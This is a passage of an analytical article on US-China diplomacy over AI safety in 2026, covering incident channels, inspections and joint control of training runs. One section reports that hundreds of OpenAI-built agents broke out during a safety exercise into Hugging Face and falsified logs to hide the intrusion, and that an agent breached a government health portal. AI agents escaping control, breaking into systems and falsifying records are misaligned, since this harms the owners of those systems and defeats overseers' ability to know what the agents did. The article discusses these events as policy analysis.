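Leading Chinese experts do not want to slow down either. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more caution on 30 November, and several Chinese specialists rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong that week, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else and would restrict only systems that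 could exceed the bounds of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which continues to operate under safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. Both approaches allow cooperation with the United States on safety. Gao's exception could cover the systems that most worry advocates of joint control, if anyone could identify them before they were trained.

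Leaders of 20 countries and the European Union do not want to leave the matter to the United States and China, and have called for a wider international body. Yuyuan Tantian's third proposal is broadly similar, and a wider body would suit Beijing if the new members took its side. It would suit Trump much less, since he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the summit in Shenzhen. The middle powers have a reasonable complaint, because an AI that escaped human control would endanger them too and they would hold neither key under a two-key arrangement. But each additional key holder would also have a veto.

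### A developer that lost track of its own agents

Each key holder has to promise that AI on its territory will stay within the agreed bounds. In July 2026 a single developer, OpenAI, failed to keep its own systems within bounds it had set. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke out during a safety exercise into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

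Neither the American government nor OpenAI had ordered the attack. If an agreement had forbidden the attack, the United States would have broken it without anyone in Washington deciding to. Bessent put the responsibility on OpenAI's management, not on "a swarm of agents", and observed that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. That may be the right way to assign blame within the United States. But if such an attack disabled another country's hospitals, that country's government would care more about whether Washington could have prevented it, and might not believe that it was an accident.

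The timing is also a problem for an incident channel. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's later report. During those four days, an American official with a direct line to Beijing could not have said who was responsible. Triolo argues more generally that each government first needs rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents at home. Even under such rules, companies could not report incidents they had not noticed.

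The false logs matter for inspection because an inspector would rely on the same records that an honest company uses to know what its systems have done. If agents can alter those records, both could be wrong. This is a reason to prefer devices that record traffic outside the developer's computers, such as the network taps that engineers are still developing.

This episode shows that a state's signature does not guarantee the behavior of every system its companies run. One episode is not enough to estimate how often such episodes will happen, and it is not evidence about Chinese developers, who may be more careful or may only disclose less.

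### First step or ceiling

The hopeful reading of 2026 is that the two countries made progress in steps. In May the two presidents agreed to talk, in September they agreed on a channel, and in November, if Bessent is right, they accepted a principle much broader than the 2024 one. Trump's language also softened. By late November he was telling Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The Cold War also offers some encouragement, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before the first SALT agreements.

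Small steps could prepare governments for larger ones. Governments that report incidents to each other will need staff who know the subject and laws that require companies to share information. They will also have to agree on what counts as a severe loss of control, and that definition could later determine when a training run must stop. Some of this work may begin below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could build trust and institutions while the federal government moved slowly. California cannot sign an arms-control treaty, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there.

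Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has something to lose by cooperating. McGuire still sees the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure. He said this before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that slightly more is possible, although it added only one sentence that was not put in writing.

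For joint control, McGuire's reading fits the evidence better, because everything the two governments have accepted is compatible with each of them trying to win. A state can report accidents and keep an officer in the chain of command without giving up any of its lead. Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding on this ground, telling CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". A lock on the next training run would directly affect competition, so what the two governments have accepted so far is weak evidence about whether they would agree to a lock.

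The pessimistic reading is weaker as a forecast. The diplomacy was barely half a year old, and governments have often accepted inspections after a scare that they had refused before it. Some opinion in the United States is also shifting. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November warning against handing society over to AI, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

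A concession by either side would be much better evidence than another round of talks. For example, Washington could relax a chip control in return for inspections, or Beijing could let American experts test a Chinese model before its release. In the short term, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University expects only a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
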